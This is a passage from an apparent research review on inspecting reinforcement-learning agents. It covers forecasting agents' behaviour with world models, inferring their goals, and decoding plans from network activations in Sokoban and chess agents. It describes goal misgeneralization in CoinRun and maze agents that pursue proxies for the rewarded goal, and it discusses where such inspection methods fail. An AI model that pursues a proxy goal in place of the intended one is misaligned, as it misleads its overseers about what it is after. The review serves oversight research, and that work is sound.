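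- In a version that displayed the character up to one step from its true position, the character vanished from the predictions.

Simulation generally lost more accuracy than reading the plans. Chung and colleagues suggest that a search can still find good moves when the predicted board is wrong, as long as its values and rewards are roughly right. A simulated policy has to respond to the faulty board, which may be unlike anything it saw in training. A Dreamer actor may do better because it learned from generated states, but the study did not include one.

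Part of the loss in the version with cancelled moves was unavoidable, because there is only a 24% chance that all five moves go ahead and no forecaster can know in advance which will fail. The researchers' model could predict only a single future. A model that samples several futures could at least have shown the uncertainty.

Chung and colleagues also predicted whether the agent would stand on a randomly chosen blue tile within five steps. Simulation with an accurate model predicted this very well. The activations of DRC and IMPALA did not help, probably because the tile had no effect on reward, so the agents did not need to represent it. With degraded models, neither plans nor simulations were consistently better, because a model that stops tracking the tile can't predict when the agent will reach it.

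These results come from one game and a five-step horizon, with only one trained agent of each kind in the degraded settings. Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of how useful a warning would be. Chung and colleagues mention the risk of false alarms, which can be large when the event is rare. Suppose a harmful act follows one state in a thousand, and a forecast catches 95% of these cases but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct.

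### Strong agents with weak models in Pong

A successful agent can have a world model that simulates its environment poorly. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues reproduced five agents that learn from imagined rollouts and froze their world models. They trained a new policy from scratch inside each frozen model, using the agent's own learning method and no further game data. They then tested each new policy in the real game, where scores run from −21 to 21.

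| Agent | Original policy | New policy from the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

The gap also appeared in other Atari games. In a set of 26 games, the new policies did worse than the originals in 23 for DreamerV3, 22 each for TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 for STORM. The researchers left out DIAMOND because of the computation it required. STORM's new policies scored zero in 13 games, including Crazy Climber, where random play earns about 10,800 points. In Pong, STORM's model sometimes failed to respond to the player's actions, which may explain why a policy could learn so little from it.

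To find the models' errors, Lu and colleagues had an independent controller, trained in the real game, play inside each one for 512 steps. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's model, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. In TWISTER's model, the ball and paddle interacted in impossible ways, and in Simulus's, the ball reversed direction for no reason. When each agent's original policy played in its own model, the videos looked consistent.

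An inspector who forecasts an agent runs its original policy, so they will usually see the consistent videos. This is partly reassuring, because the model learned from experience this policy collected and should be most accurate along the policy's usual paths. He et al. found the same pattern in MuZero's model.

But a consistent video can still be wrong. A ball that rebounds at a slightly wrong angle looks normal but leads to a different rally. The researchers inspected the videos by eye and did not report how closely the original policies' rollouts matched the real game. The policy was also trained inside this model, so it may have learned to play in ways that never expose the model's faults.

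The forecast is least reliable when something pushes the agent off its usual path, such as a new opponent or an inspector who forces a different first move to see what follows. An inspector should therefore also run an independent policy in the model. If that policy exposes model faults in a region the forecast passes through, the forecast is less trustworthy there, even if its video looks clean.

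A world model can lose a small object such as the Pong ball with little effect on its average accuracy, because the object fills only a few pixels. Lu and colleagues gave errors around the ball extra weight in training, then again trained new policies inside the frozen models, this time directly on the generated images. Scores rose by 6 to 12 points for four of the five models, but none of the policies came close to the maximum score, and STORM's stayed at the minimum.

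The researchers suggest that the world models work less as simulators than as a source of extra examples close to the policy's current behavior. To test this, they froze each world model at various points while the policy kept learning. DreamerV3 reached 1.0 when its model kept updating and between −19 and −21 when it did not. DIAMOND also got worse, but Simulus did somewhat better with a frozen model, so the explanation is incomplete. For DreamerV3 at least, an inspector should pair a policy with the world model saved at the same moment, because an older copy may not cover what the policy does now.

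The study trained each agent only once, so some of the differences between designs could be chance. The retraining test also demands more of a world model than forecasting the original agent does. A new policy begins with random moves, which lead it to situations the trained agent rarely meets, and training then rewards it for exploiting any model error that increases its reward. The low scores show that these models can't replace the game, but they don't measure how inaccurate a forecast of the original agent would be.

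### Forecasts checked against real robots

Robotics researchers have compared simulated behaviour with real outcomes on a larger scale, usually by running the policy in a separate video model rather than one it learned from. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), the Gemini Robotics Team at Google DeepMind adapted a video generator to follow a robot's movements. The policy chose actions based on the generated camera views, the model generated what followed, and people judged whether the robot had succeeded after eight seconds.

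The team compared the results with more than 1,600 real trials. The simulation ranked eight versions of the policy accurately but underestimated their success rates. It also predicted which changes to the scene would hurt one policy most, with a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and real success rates. Some videos showed how the policy would fail. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, for example, the policy reached for a more familiar banana. The team also found unsafe behaviour in the simulation and reproduced examples of it on a real robot.

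A world model can generate a plausible scene while ignoring small differences in the robot's movements, so realistic video alone does not ensure accurate forecasts. In *Learning What Actions Change* (2026), the correlation between predicted and real success rates on one type of robot arm rose from 0.47 to 0.79 after researchers trained the model to reproduce the effects of small, deliberate disturbances to the robot's actions. On a two-armed robot, the same training raised the correlation from 0.33 to 0.49, while a standard measure of video quality got slightly worse.

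Both teams forecast success rates over many attempts, so errors in individual videos can cancel out. Their correlations do not establish how often the model is right about a single attempt, which is what an inspector needs to know before letting a robot proceed.

### Running the model backwards

A forecast starts from the actual state of the world, whereas Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, tried to show people what the world would have to look like for the agent to act differently. They extended DreamerV3 with a reverse world model, which predicts the previous state from a state and the action that led to it. It trains on the same recordings as the ordinary model, in reverse order.

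Suppose an agent walks past a cow when the user expected it to collect milk. The ordinary model predicts the state that collecting milk would have produced. The reverse model works back from that state to one that could have come before it, and the decoder turns this earlier state into a picture. If the picture shows the cow somewhere other than where it actually stands, the user can infer that the agent is relying on the cow's old position.

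Singh and colleagues tested these pictures on 70 people. Each person watched four videos of an agent failing to make coffee from a fictional recipe in a simple game world. In each video, the researchers had moved, blocked or removed an object. Everyone also saw four snapshots of the agent's attempt, and 37 people saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Participants had to pick the object and what had happened to it from lists that allowed 16 combinations, so a random guess had a 6% chance of being right.

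| Change to the world | Correct with generated pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All four | 65% | 27% |

People with the pictures took about as long as the others, found the task less demanding, and were more satisfied and more trusting. They were also much more accurate, with gains in every scenario.

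The study's design made the explanations easier than they would be in practice. The researchers trained each agent in a single unchanging world and deliberately made it too specialized to cope with changes. A picture of what such an agent expects is therefore likely to resemble that world, and comparing it with the snapshot shows what changed. The study had no group that saw an ordinary picture of the world before the change, and such a picture might have helped just as much.

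The agent also might not have chosen the desired action in a plausible earlier state. The reverse model learns which states tend to come before an action and its result, so it picks up the policy's preferences only indirectly, through recordings of the agent's actions. An inspector can check this by giving the generated state to the actor and seeing whether the desired action becomes the most probable. Singh and colleagues describe no such check. Without it, the extra trust participants reported could be misplaced, because a wrong picture might look just as convincing as a correct one.

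### What will happen, but not why

Even a perfect forecast covers only one sense of intention, what the agent will do next. Suppose a lamp marks the corridor with the larger reward, and it has hung over the left corridor throughout training. One agent has learned to follow the lamp and another to turn left. Their policies produce the same forecast, with the same spread, but the agents would behave differently if someone moved the lamp.

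An inspector can look for the difference by editing the starting state so that the lamp hangs on the right, then running the forecasts again. However, the model's training data never included a lamp there, so it may generate a scene that neither policy can interpret. If the edit works and one agent follows the lamp, the inspector learns that this agent responds to the lamp, but not whether it would follow the lamp to a corridor that no longer gave any reward.

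## Inferring what the agent is after

The agent that follows the lamp and the agent that turns left take the same corridor, so a forecast of their movements does not distinguish them. To infer an agent's goal, an inspector can examine its human-readable parts, which are the dynamics, the reward predictor and the value network.

### One model, several actors

The dynamics describe what follows from each action. A model that predicts a pushed vase will fall is equally useful for training an agent to protect vases and one to break them.

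In *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020) trained two actors with different purposes on one world model. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explores without a task. Five small networks learn to predict the features of the next image, and the variance among their predictions serves as the reward. This variance is high in unfamiliar situations and shrinks as data comes in, so an actor trained on it in imagination learns to seek out what the model has not yet learned. When the agent is then given a reward function for a task such as walking, it trains a reward predictor on its stored experience, and a new actor learns the task inside the same world model. On 20 control tasks with camera images, these new actors came close to Dreamer agents that had received the task's rewards all along.

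The DreamerV3 agents in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (Keller, Kutscher and colleagues, 2026) have both kinds of actor. An exploration actor learns from one of 24 rewards that the agent computes for itself, such as its own prediction error. A task actor learns from a predicted task reward, and its training changes neither the world model nor the exploration actor. After a million steps of exploration, many of the task actors performed as well across 25 control tasks as agents trained on the task from the start. In Craftax, a game of gathering and crafting, the best task actor reached 51% of the performance of agents trained that way.

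An inspector has to find out which actor is running to know what such an agent is after. While the agent explores, it can contain a working reward predictor for the task, but the exploring actor never receives the predictor's output. An inspector who found the predictor could wrongly conclude that the agent was attempting the task.

The dynamics do contain one clue to what the agent is after. Keller and colleagues let the exploration reward affect the model only through the experience that the explorer collects, so the model should be most accurate where some earlier actor spent its time. But accuracy is a poor guide to what attracts the current actor. In Plan2Explore, high accuracy suggests that a place no longer attracts the explorer, because the explorer loses its reward for visiting a place once the model predicts it well.

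### Values and belief maps

The reward predictor learns what training rewarded. Its predictions are evidence about the agent's aim, since training strengthened whatever actions led to reward. However, the predictor learned from the same limited experience as the actor. If the reward always came from a coin in the same corner, the predictor may have learned to associate reward with the corner rather than the coin.

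The value network combines rewards and dynamics into one number per state, and the number alone isn't enough to work out how it was produced. Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020), in *What Did You Think Would Happen?*, show this with an example of two decisions in a row. The agent first moves up to state 1 or down to state 2, and neither move gives a reward. From state 1, moving up again gives a reward of 2 and moving down gives 1. From state 2, moving down again gives 2 and moving up gives 1. Without discounting, both first moves have a value of 2. A value of 2 at the start therefore fits both an agent that expects to go up twice and one that expects to go down twice. Yau and colleagues conclude that nobody can recover the expected future from the values after training, so the learner has to record it during training.

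Their record is called a belief map. For each state s and action a, the map H(s, a) is a table that counts how often the agent expects to pass through every other state and action afterwards, with later visits discounted. Whenever Q-learning updates Q(s, a), the learner also updates the map:

H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + η[1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*) − H(s, a)]

Here a* is the action with the highest value in the next state s′, and 1(s, a) is a table with a 1 in the entry for s and a and zeros elsewhere. This is the Q-learning update with 1(s, a), which records the visit, in place of the reward. The map is close to a successor representation, but each of its updates corresponds to one value update.

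Yau and colleagues prove that multiplying each expected visit in the map by its reward and adding up the products always gives Q(s, a). The proof is by induction. Both tables start at zero, so the claim holds at first. Suppose it holds before an update. The new map is (1 − η) H(s, a) + η[1(s, a) + γ H(s′, a*)]. Multiplying by the rewards and adding up turns H(s, a) into Q(s, a), 1(s, a) into the reward r, and H(s′, a*) into Q(s′, a*). The result is (1 − η) Q(s, a) + η[r + γ Q(s′, a*)], which is the value that Q-learning computes.

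Suppose an agent in the chain goes up twice in each of its first two episodes, with η at 0.5. Q for the first move up is then 0.5. The map gives the same value, because it contains 0.25 expected visits to the second move up, which has a reward of 2. Once learning has finished, both first moves have a value of 2, but the map for "up" contains one visit to the upper reward and the map for "down" contains one visit to the lower reward.

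Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed store of experience. Its map showed that it stopped taking cards too early because it overestimated the chance that another card would take it over 21. In a taxi game, the map at first showed several possible routes to the passenger and the destination, then narrowed to one as the trip went on. In one state, the best and second-best actions had equal values but different maps, as in the chain.

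The guarantee holds for tables that start at zero and for rewards that depend only on the state and action. It doesn't hold for neural networks, which start with random parameters, and Yau and colleagues warn that a map learned by a network could indicate the wrong intention. Checking the map against the values might not reveal the mistake. For example, if someone swapped the two maps in the chain, each would still add up to 2. The tabular map can be trusted because it is built from the same updates as the values, which is much stronger evidence than agreement between the two totals.

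The impossibility proof applies only to people who have just the values. Anyone who has the policy and a world model can run the policy from the start of the chain and see whether the agent goes up or down. For a Q-learner, a belief map adds something to that simulation because the agent acts on the values the map explains. Dreamer's actor doesn't consult the critic when it acts, so a map attached to the critic would explain the critic's estimate but not the action. Even a good simulation leaves it unclear what the agent is trying to achieve by taking that path.

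### Many rewards, one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell developed the first algorithms in 2000. According to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), this early work looked for the reward under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. Some such rule is necessary because many reward functions are consistent with the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal.

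An agent can step left or right along a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. Throughout training, there is a door at square 5. Reward A gives 1 for arriving at the door, and reward B gives 1 for arriving at square 5. Either way, the episode then ends. With a discount factor of 0.9, squares 1 to 4 have values of 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1 under both rewards, and the best move is always to the right. Because the two rewards are equal at every step of training, two agents trained with the same random numbers, one on A and one on B, would end up with identical network weights.

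Now someone moves the door to square 1 and starts the agent at square 3. Reward A favours going left and reward B favours going right. Which way the agent goes depends on how its network generalises to the door's new position. Nothing inside the agent records which of the two rewards its developers intended.

Rewards that look different can also produce the same choices. For example, we could add to reward B a bonus of 0.9 for each step into square 3 and a penalty of 1 for each step out of it. The penalty comes one step after the bonus, so it is discounted to 0.9 and cancels the bonus exactly, and the best policy does not change. But a person who read this reward would think that the agent likes the middle of the row. This is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step from s to s′, where Φ can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of an episode.

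Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how ambiguous an agent's reward remains with unlimited data. If the agent always acts optimally, then for any choice of state values, some reward function produces those values and makes only the observed actions optimal, so an observer can't tell from the behaviour which one the agent has. If the agent instead picks better actions with higher probability, according to a known formula, its probabilities determine the reward except for potential shaping and for moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the average. This is another reason to log an actor's probabilities, although a trained actor may not follow any such formula closely.

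All the candidate rewards lead to the same best policy in the original environment, so the ambiguity is harmless if that policy is all someone wants to compute. It matters when the environment changes. Skalse and colleagues prove that if rewards can depend on the resulting state, then wherever an action's consequences change, the inferred reward for that action can be anything. In the row of squares, no step in training led to a door at square 1, so the agent's behaviour doesn't limit the reward we could infer for that step.

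Observing the agent in many different environments reduces this ambiguity if the agent acts optimally in each. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it may not help if the agent's rationality is also unknown. They treat behaviour as the output of a planner, a procedure that turns a reward into a policy, and prove that any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner. The same behaviour could come from an agent that competently pursues a reward R, one that pursues the opposite of R but does everything backwards, or one that has no preferences.

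Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the contrived ones. The backwards agent takes only slightly longer to describe than the competent one, and the shortest descriptions include empty ones, such as a reward for doing whatever the agent does. Part of the argument is informal, because the length of a description depends on the language used to write it. They write about human preferences, but an amortized policy also departs from rationality in a systematic way.

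In the two-corridor example, the agent keeps going left after its world model has learned that the right corridor pays more. It may be pursuing payoffs with an outdated policy, or it may favour the left corridor for its own sake. It may even be good at avoiding payoffs. The first explanation is correct, but an algorithm that assumes a rational agent and uses the current world model would rule it out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need assumptions that no observation can supply. For an artificial agent, the training record can supply some of them by showing that the policy has not been updated since the payoffs changed, but it does not show what the policy learned to pursue.

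### The coin, the wall and the right-hand side

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) ran the equivalent of the moved-door test on trained agents. They define goal misgeneralization as a failure in which an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one rewarded in training. Their agents have an actor and a critic but no world model.

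In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points, the game's only reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent still ran skilfully to the end and generally ignored the coin.

They found the same pattern in other games:

- A mouse trained to reach cheese in the upper right corner of mazes kept going to that corner after the cheese moved.
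- An agent trained to reach a yellow diagonal line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It went for the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour rather than the shape.
- An agent rewarded for opening chests trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. With twice as many keys as chests, it collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless. Sometimes it even tried to collect the keys displayed in its inventory.

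In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find it anywhere in the level. In the cheese mazes, however, the mouse kept relying on location until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large, so no fixed amount of variety makes an agent safe to trust.

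Langosco and colleagues then compared the critic with the actor. Across 950 images, the critic's value was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. To separate the effect of the wall from that of the direction of travel, they made the end wall passable. The critic gave its highest values to states just before the wall. An agent that sought those states would have stopped there, but the actor went through the wall all 114 times it reached one.

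| Possible aim | Training levels | Coin moved | End wall passable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect the coin (what the reward paid for) | Goes to the right-hand end | Goes to the coin | Goes to the coin |
| Reach the end wall (what the critic valued) | Goes to the right-hand end | Goes to the right-hand end | Stops at the wall |
| Keep moving right | Goes to the right-hand end | Goes to the right-hand end | Passes through the wall |
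| What the agent did | Went to the right-hand end | Usually went to the right-hand end | Passed through the wall |

An inspector who read this agent's reward function would have concluded that it was after the coin, and one who read its critic would have concluded that it was after the wall. Neither aim predicts what it did. The critic had trained the actor, so its estimates were evidence of the agent's aim in the training levels, where those two aims and the one it acted on coincide.

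Further tests in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) suggest that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all, so it would also be too strong to say that the agent preferred the end of the level to the coin. A Dreamer agent is more likely to represent the coin because it learns to reconstruct images, but its actor might still have learned to ignore it.

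### Measuring how goal-directed a policy is

An agent that misses the coin might have a different goal or might be incompetent. To tell these apart, Langosco and colleagues compared how well two hypotheses explain an agent's path through a small grid, one that the agent is heading for some square and the other that it is following an arbitrary rule. The probability that the agent was heading for some square was 0.9999 for a policy that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started elsewhere. The calculation requires a list of all possible goals and quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

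MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the comparison into a graded score. They consider agents that pursue a proposed goal U at every level of competence, from random to perfect. They then measure how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the observed behaviour than random guessing does. In their example, a mouse knows whether cheese lies to the left or the right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives the cheese side a probability of 0.8, for an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing scores log ½ = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

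A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure is unsigned. MacDermott and colleagues note that a sign could be added, which would separate seeking from avoiding. Other limits are harder to remove:

- The score depends on the situations in which the agent was observed. In the row of squares, rewards A and B get the same score until the door moves.
- Means can look like ends. If everything the agent does affects its target only through some intermediate variable, it will appear at least as goal-directed toward the intermediate variable as toward the target.
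- A low score may mean that nobody thought to measure the variable the agent cares about.

The calculation also requires running other policies in the environment. A world model could replace the environment, but it may be inaccurate for policies unlike the agent's own, as the retraining experiments in Pong showed. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) instead uses the ratio of a policy's likelihood under a goal-directed way of generating policies to its likelihood under a less goal-directed one.

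*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on finding its way to a goal square in grids described in text. Its choices became less accurate as the grids grew larger and more cluttered, but rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference. Limited ability would produce more errors on harder grids, so the errors were weak evidence that the model lacked the goal.

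When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. After the researchers removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another maze with two equally short routes, one of which had a useless key on it, the agent collected the key 67% of the time. It reached the goal in 71% of those attempts, compared with 76% in the same maze without the key, a difference that could be due to chance. The keys affected its route, but someone who had seen the agent only in grids with locked doors would have had no reason to suspect that it went after keys it didn't need.

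Arghal and colleagues also cite a proof by Bellot and colleagues (2025) that differences between an agent's internal model and the real environment limit what anyone can infer about its goals from its behaviour. A readable world model can help. If an agent walks to an empty cupboard and its world model predicts a cup inside, wanting the cup is a better explanation than liking cupboards. This inference is safest when the policy was trained on that prediction.

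All these methods test goals that a person has proposed. In *Intention-aware policy graphs*, Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues (2024) watch an agent from outside, describe its situations in terms that people chose, and count which actions it takes and what follows. The user then proposes a desire, such as delivering soup, and the method calculates how strongly the agent's behaviour in each situation supports it. The user can also look at situations that no proposed desire explains and propose another.

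Someone with access to the world model can test the proposed goals against each other by planning inside the model for each one, finding states where the plans diverge, and checking which way the actor goes there. In CoinRun, this would have led to levels with the coin in the middle. The model's training data may not include such levels, so the decisive test may still have to take place in the real game. The test can also rule out only goals that someone has proposed. Moving right is the best of the three explanations for the CoinRun agent, but an agent that headed for whatever part of the level it had not yet seen would also have gone through the wall.

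## Looking for plans inside the policy network

In the CoinRun tests, the evidence for the agent's aim was its route and the critic's estimates. An inspector can also look for a plan inside the policy network. A network that returns an action in one pass leaves no search tree to read, so any plan it makes exists only as activations, the numbers its units take on for a given input.

Activations can help to predict behaviour without containing a plan. Chung and colleagues found that the activations of Sokoban agents moderately improved forecasts of the agents' next moves, but they could not tell whether the activations held a plan or described the board in a form that is easier to learn from. Researchers use three tools to distinguish between these explanations.

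### Probes, patches and edits

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a network's activations. A linear probe gives each possible answer k a score w_k · g, where g is the list of activations and w_k is a list of weights for that answer. To look for a plan, researchers train the probe to predict a future event, such as the direction in which the agent will next push a box. The probe may do part of the calculation itself, so they compare it with a probe trained on the raw input or on an untrained copy of the network. Even if the probe beats these baselines, the information it finds is only a correlate, and the agent's action may not depend on it.

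In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs that differ in one detail, copy some activations from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. A large change means that the output depends on those activations, but it does not show what they represent.

Steering edits the decoded plan. Suppose g is (1, 1.5) and the probe's weights are (1, 0) for "left" and (0, 1) for "right". The scores are 1 and 1.5, so the probe's answer is "right". Adding the weights for "left" to g gives (2, 1.5), which changes the answer to "left". The arithmetic guarantees this change, so the evidence has to come from what the agent does next. If it goes left, along a route that fits the edited plan, its action depends on what the probe decoded.

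### Look-ahead in a chess network

The policy network of Leela Chess Zero has the same role as AlphaZero's prior. It learned from the results of searches by an earlier network, so it is an amortized policy. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for representations of future moves in a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. This network has separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can examine what it stores for a particular square.

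The researchers used about 22,500 chess puzzles with a single winning line. Leela's policy solves all of them without search, but a smaller version of the network does not, so simple rules of thumb are less likely to be enough. If each player's turn counts as one move, the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. For patching, the researchers altered each position slightly, for example by removing a piece, so that Leela's choice changed but the smaller network's hardly did.

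The results point to look-ahead in three ways:

- Patching the square where the third move lands, in layer 10, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. That would take a probability of 50% down to 13%. The largest effect among the other squares, leaving out the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged 0.55.
- One attention head, a component that passes information between squares, often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Setting that single connection to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect.
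- A probe predicted where the third move would land with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

The first two results show that the network's choice depends on information stored on the square where a future move will land, but the network could have learned to recognize squares that matter in certain attacks without calculating the line. The puzzles are also unusual because in 83% of them the first two moves land on the same square, typically when the player sacrifices a piece and the opponent takes it. The effects were weaker in the rest. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares several lines.

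Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles with two about equally good first moves to test whether the network weighs both. Disrupting the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it does. Cruz also found traces of the fifth and seventh moves, although the seventh seems to be near the limit of the network's look-ahead.

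Probes could also decode the opponent's replies, but patching the squares of those replies had no significant direct effect when those squares differed from the player's own. The replies may therefore only correlate with what the network uses to choose a move, or the network may use them in a way that patching one square at a time misses. Cruz concludes that these methods cannot settle whether the network plans or matches sophisticated patterns.

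### A winning line that the network does not play

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found thousands of positions where a decoded line doesn't predict the move. They passed each layer's activations in the same Leela network directly to the policy output, skipping the later layers, to get the move the network would have played if it had stopped there. In what they call forgotten puzzles, the solution appears at an intermediate layer but the final output is a different move. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

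The signs of look-ahead also appeared in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's square had an outsized effect, and a probe decoded the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. In 97.0% of cases, the network's value output also rated the position after the correct move above the one after the chosen move. About 87% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead.

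Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour caution. To test this, they steered layer 13 to put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats, using a direction computed from positions in ordinary games. This recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the solve rate rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. The edit changed a general tendency rather than a decoded plan, and they do not explain how the network implements that tendency.

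The search that generates training data gave the correct move 93.1% of its visits on average when run on the forgotten puzzles, so the training target was not the problem. These positions probably never came up in training, and the network seems to have applied a heuristic that works in ordinary games. This policy–planner gap arises largely in the network's last feed-forward layer, because 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles were still solved just before it.

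The full engine finds these moves with enough search, but it needs more simulations than it would with the second-to-last layer's policy as its prior. An inspector who decoded the winning line and confirmed by patching that it raised the probability of its first move would still have forecast the wrong move, because the increase was not enough to make that move the network's choice.

### Recurrent agents in Sokoban

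The clearest evidence of a plan comes from agents that have no world model. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) introduced one of them, the DRC, a recurrent agent that Chung and colleagues later tested. It keeps several grids of numbers, each with one cell for every square of the board. Before each move, it runs three layers three times, so information can travel across the board.

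After a billion training steps, the DRC solved 99% of new Sokoban levels with four boxes. A large ordinary network solved 96%, and I2A, an agent that runs imagined rollouts through a model, solved 84%. Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They looked for good performance in new situations, learning from little data, and better results with more time to compute, and the DRC showed all three. They also asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a network that imitates a planner almost perfectly. The mechanism matters to someone inspecting the network, because they can read a plan only if the network represents one.

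*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines a planning agent as one that forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The researchers trained linear probes on the network's activations to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if any, and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if any. These probes were far more accurate than probes trained on the raw board. The predicted directions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets, and they became more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for five steps while it continued computing.

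Bush and colleagues then edited the plan. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and another 200 with a short and a long route for a box. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" weights to the network's activations on the short route, and also added its weights for a direction that leads into the long route. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route.

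| Edited layer | Agent's route: plan edit | Agent's route: random edit | Box's route: plan edit | Box's route: random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The success rates for random edits varied widely between sets of random weights, but the plan edits did better in every layer. The plan edits also shifted behaviour toward the edited plan over whole episodes. This is much stronger evidence than patching, which shows only that some information matters. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it rests mainly on examples of decoded routes changing after they ran into an obstacle.

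### How the Sokoban plan is built

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that individual grids in their DRC agent represent the plan, so probes are unnecessary. They call these grids path channels. In a path channel for "right", a high number on a square means that a box there will go right. Clearing the stored values of the 59 path channels at each step reduced the solve rate by 57.6%. Clearing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%.

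Taufeeque and colleagues also tested edits on 10,000 moves and measured how often they made the agent take a chosen alternative action. Editing the channels for box movement worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for edits based on a probe. For the agent's own movement, the success rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. They attribute the difference to the probes also giving weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to which activations to edit.

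Because the channels are readable, the researchers could trace how the network's weights build a plan:

1. The network marks squares next to boxes and targets as the beginnings of paths.
2. Small sets of weights extend each path one square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles add negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it.
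4. Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

Multiplying the weights in step 2 by 1.4 let an agent trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 level. These weights contain part of a world model, since they encode which square a push in each direction leads to.

The channels also act somewhat like a value estimate, but they don't match the training reward. Training subtracted 0.1 for every step, yet the numbers in the channels do not fall as a path gets longer. The agent usually takes the shorter path because that path connects the box and target first. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make it take the longer one. Someone predicting the agent's behavior from the reward function would correctly expect it to prefer short paths in ordinary levels, but would be wrong about why.

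Sokoban makes it unusually easy to look for plans inside the network, because each cell of the network's memory corresponds to a square on the board. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in an ordinary feedforward network and in an agent that plays a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Foraging agents

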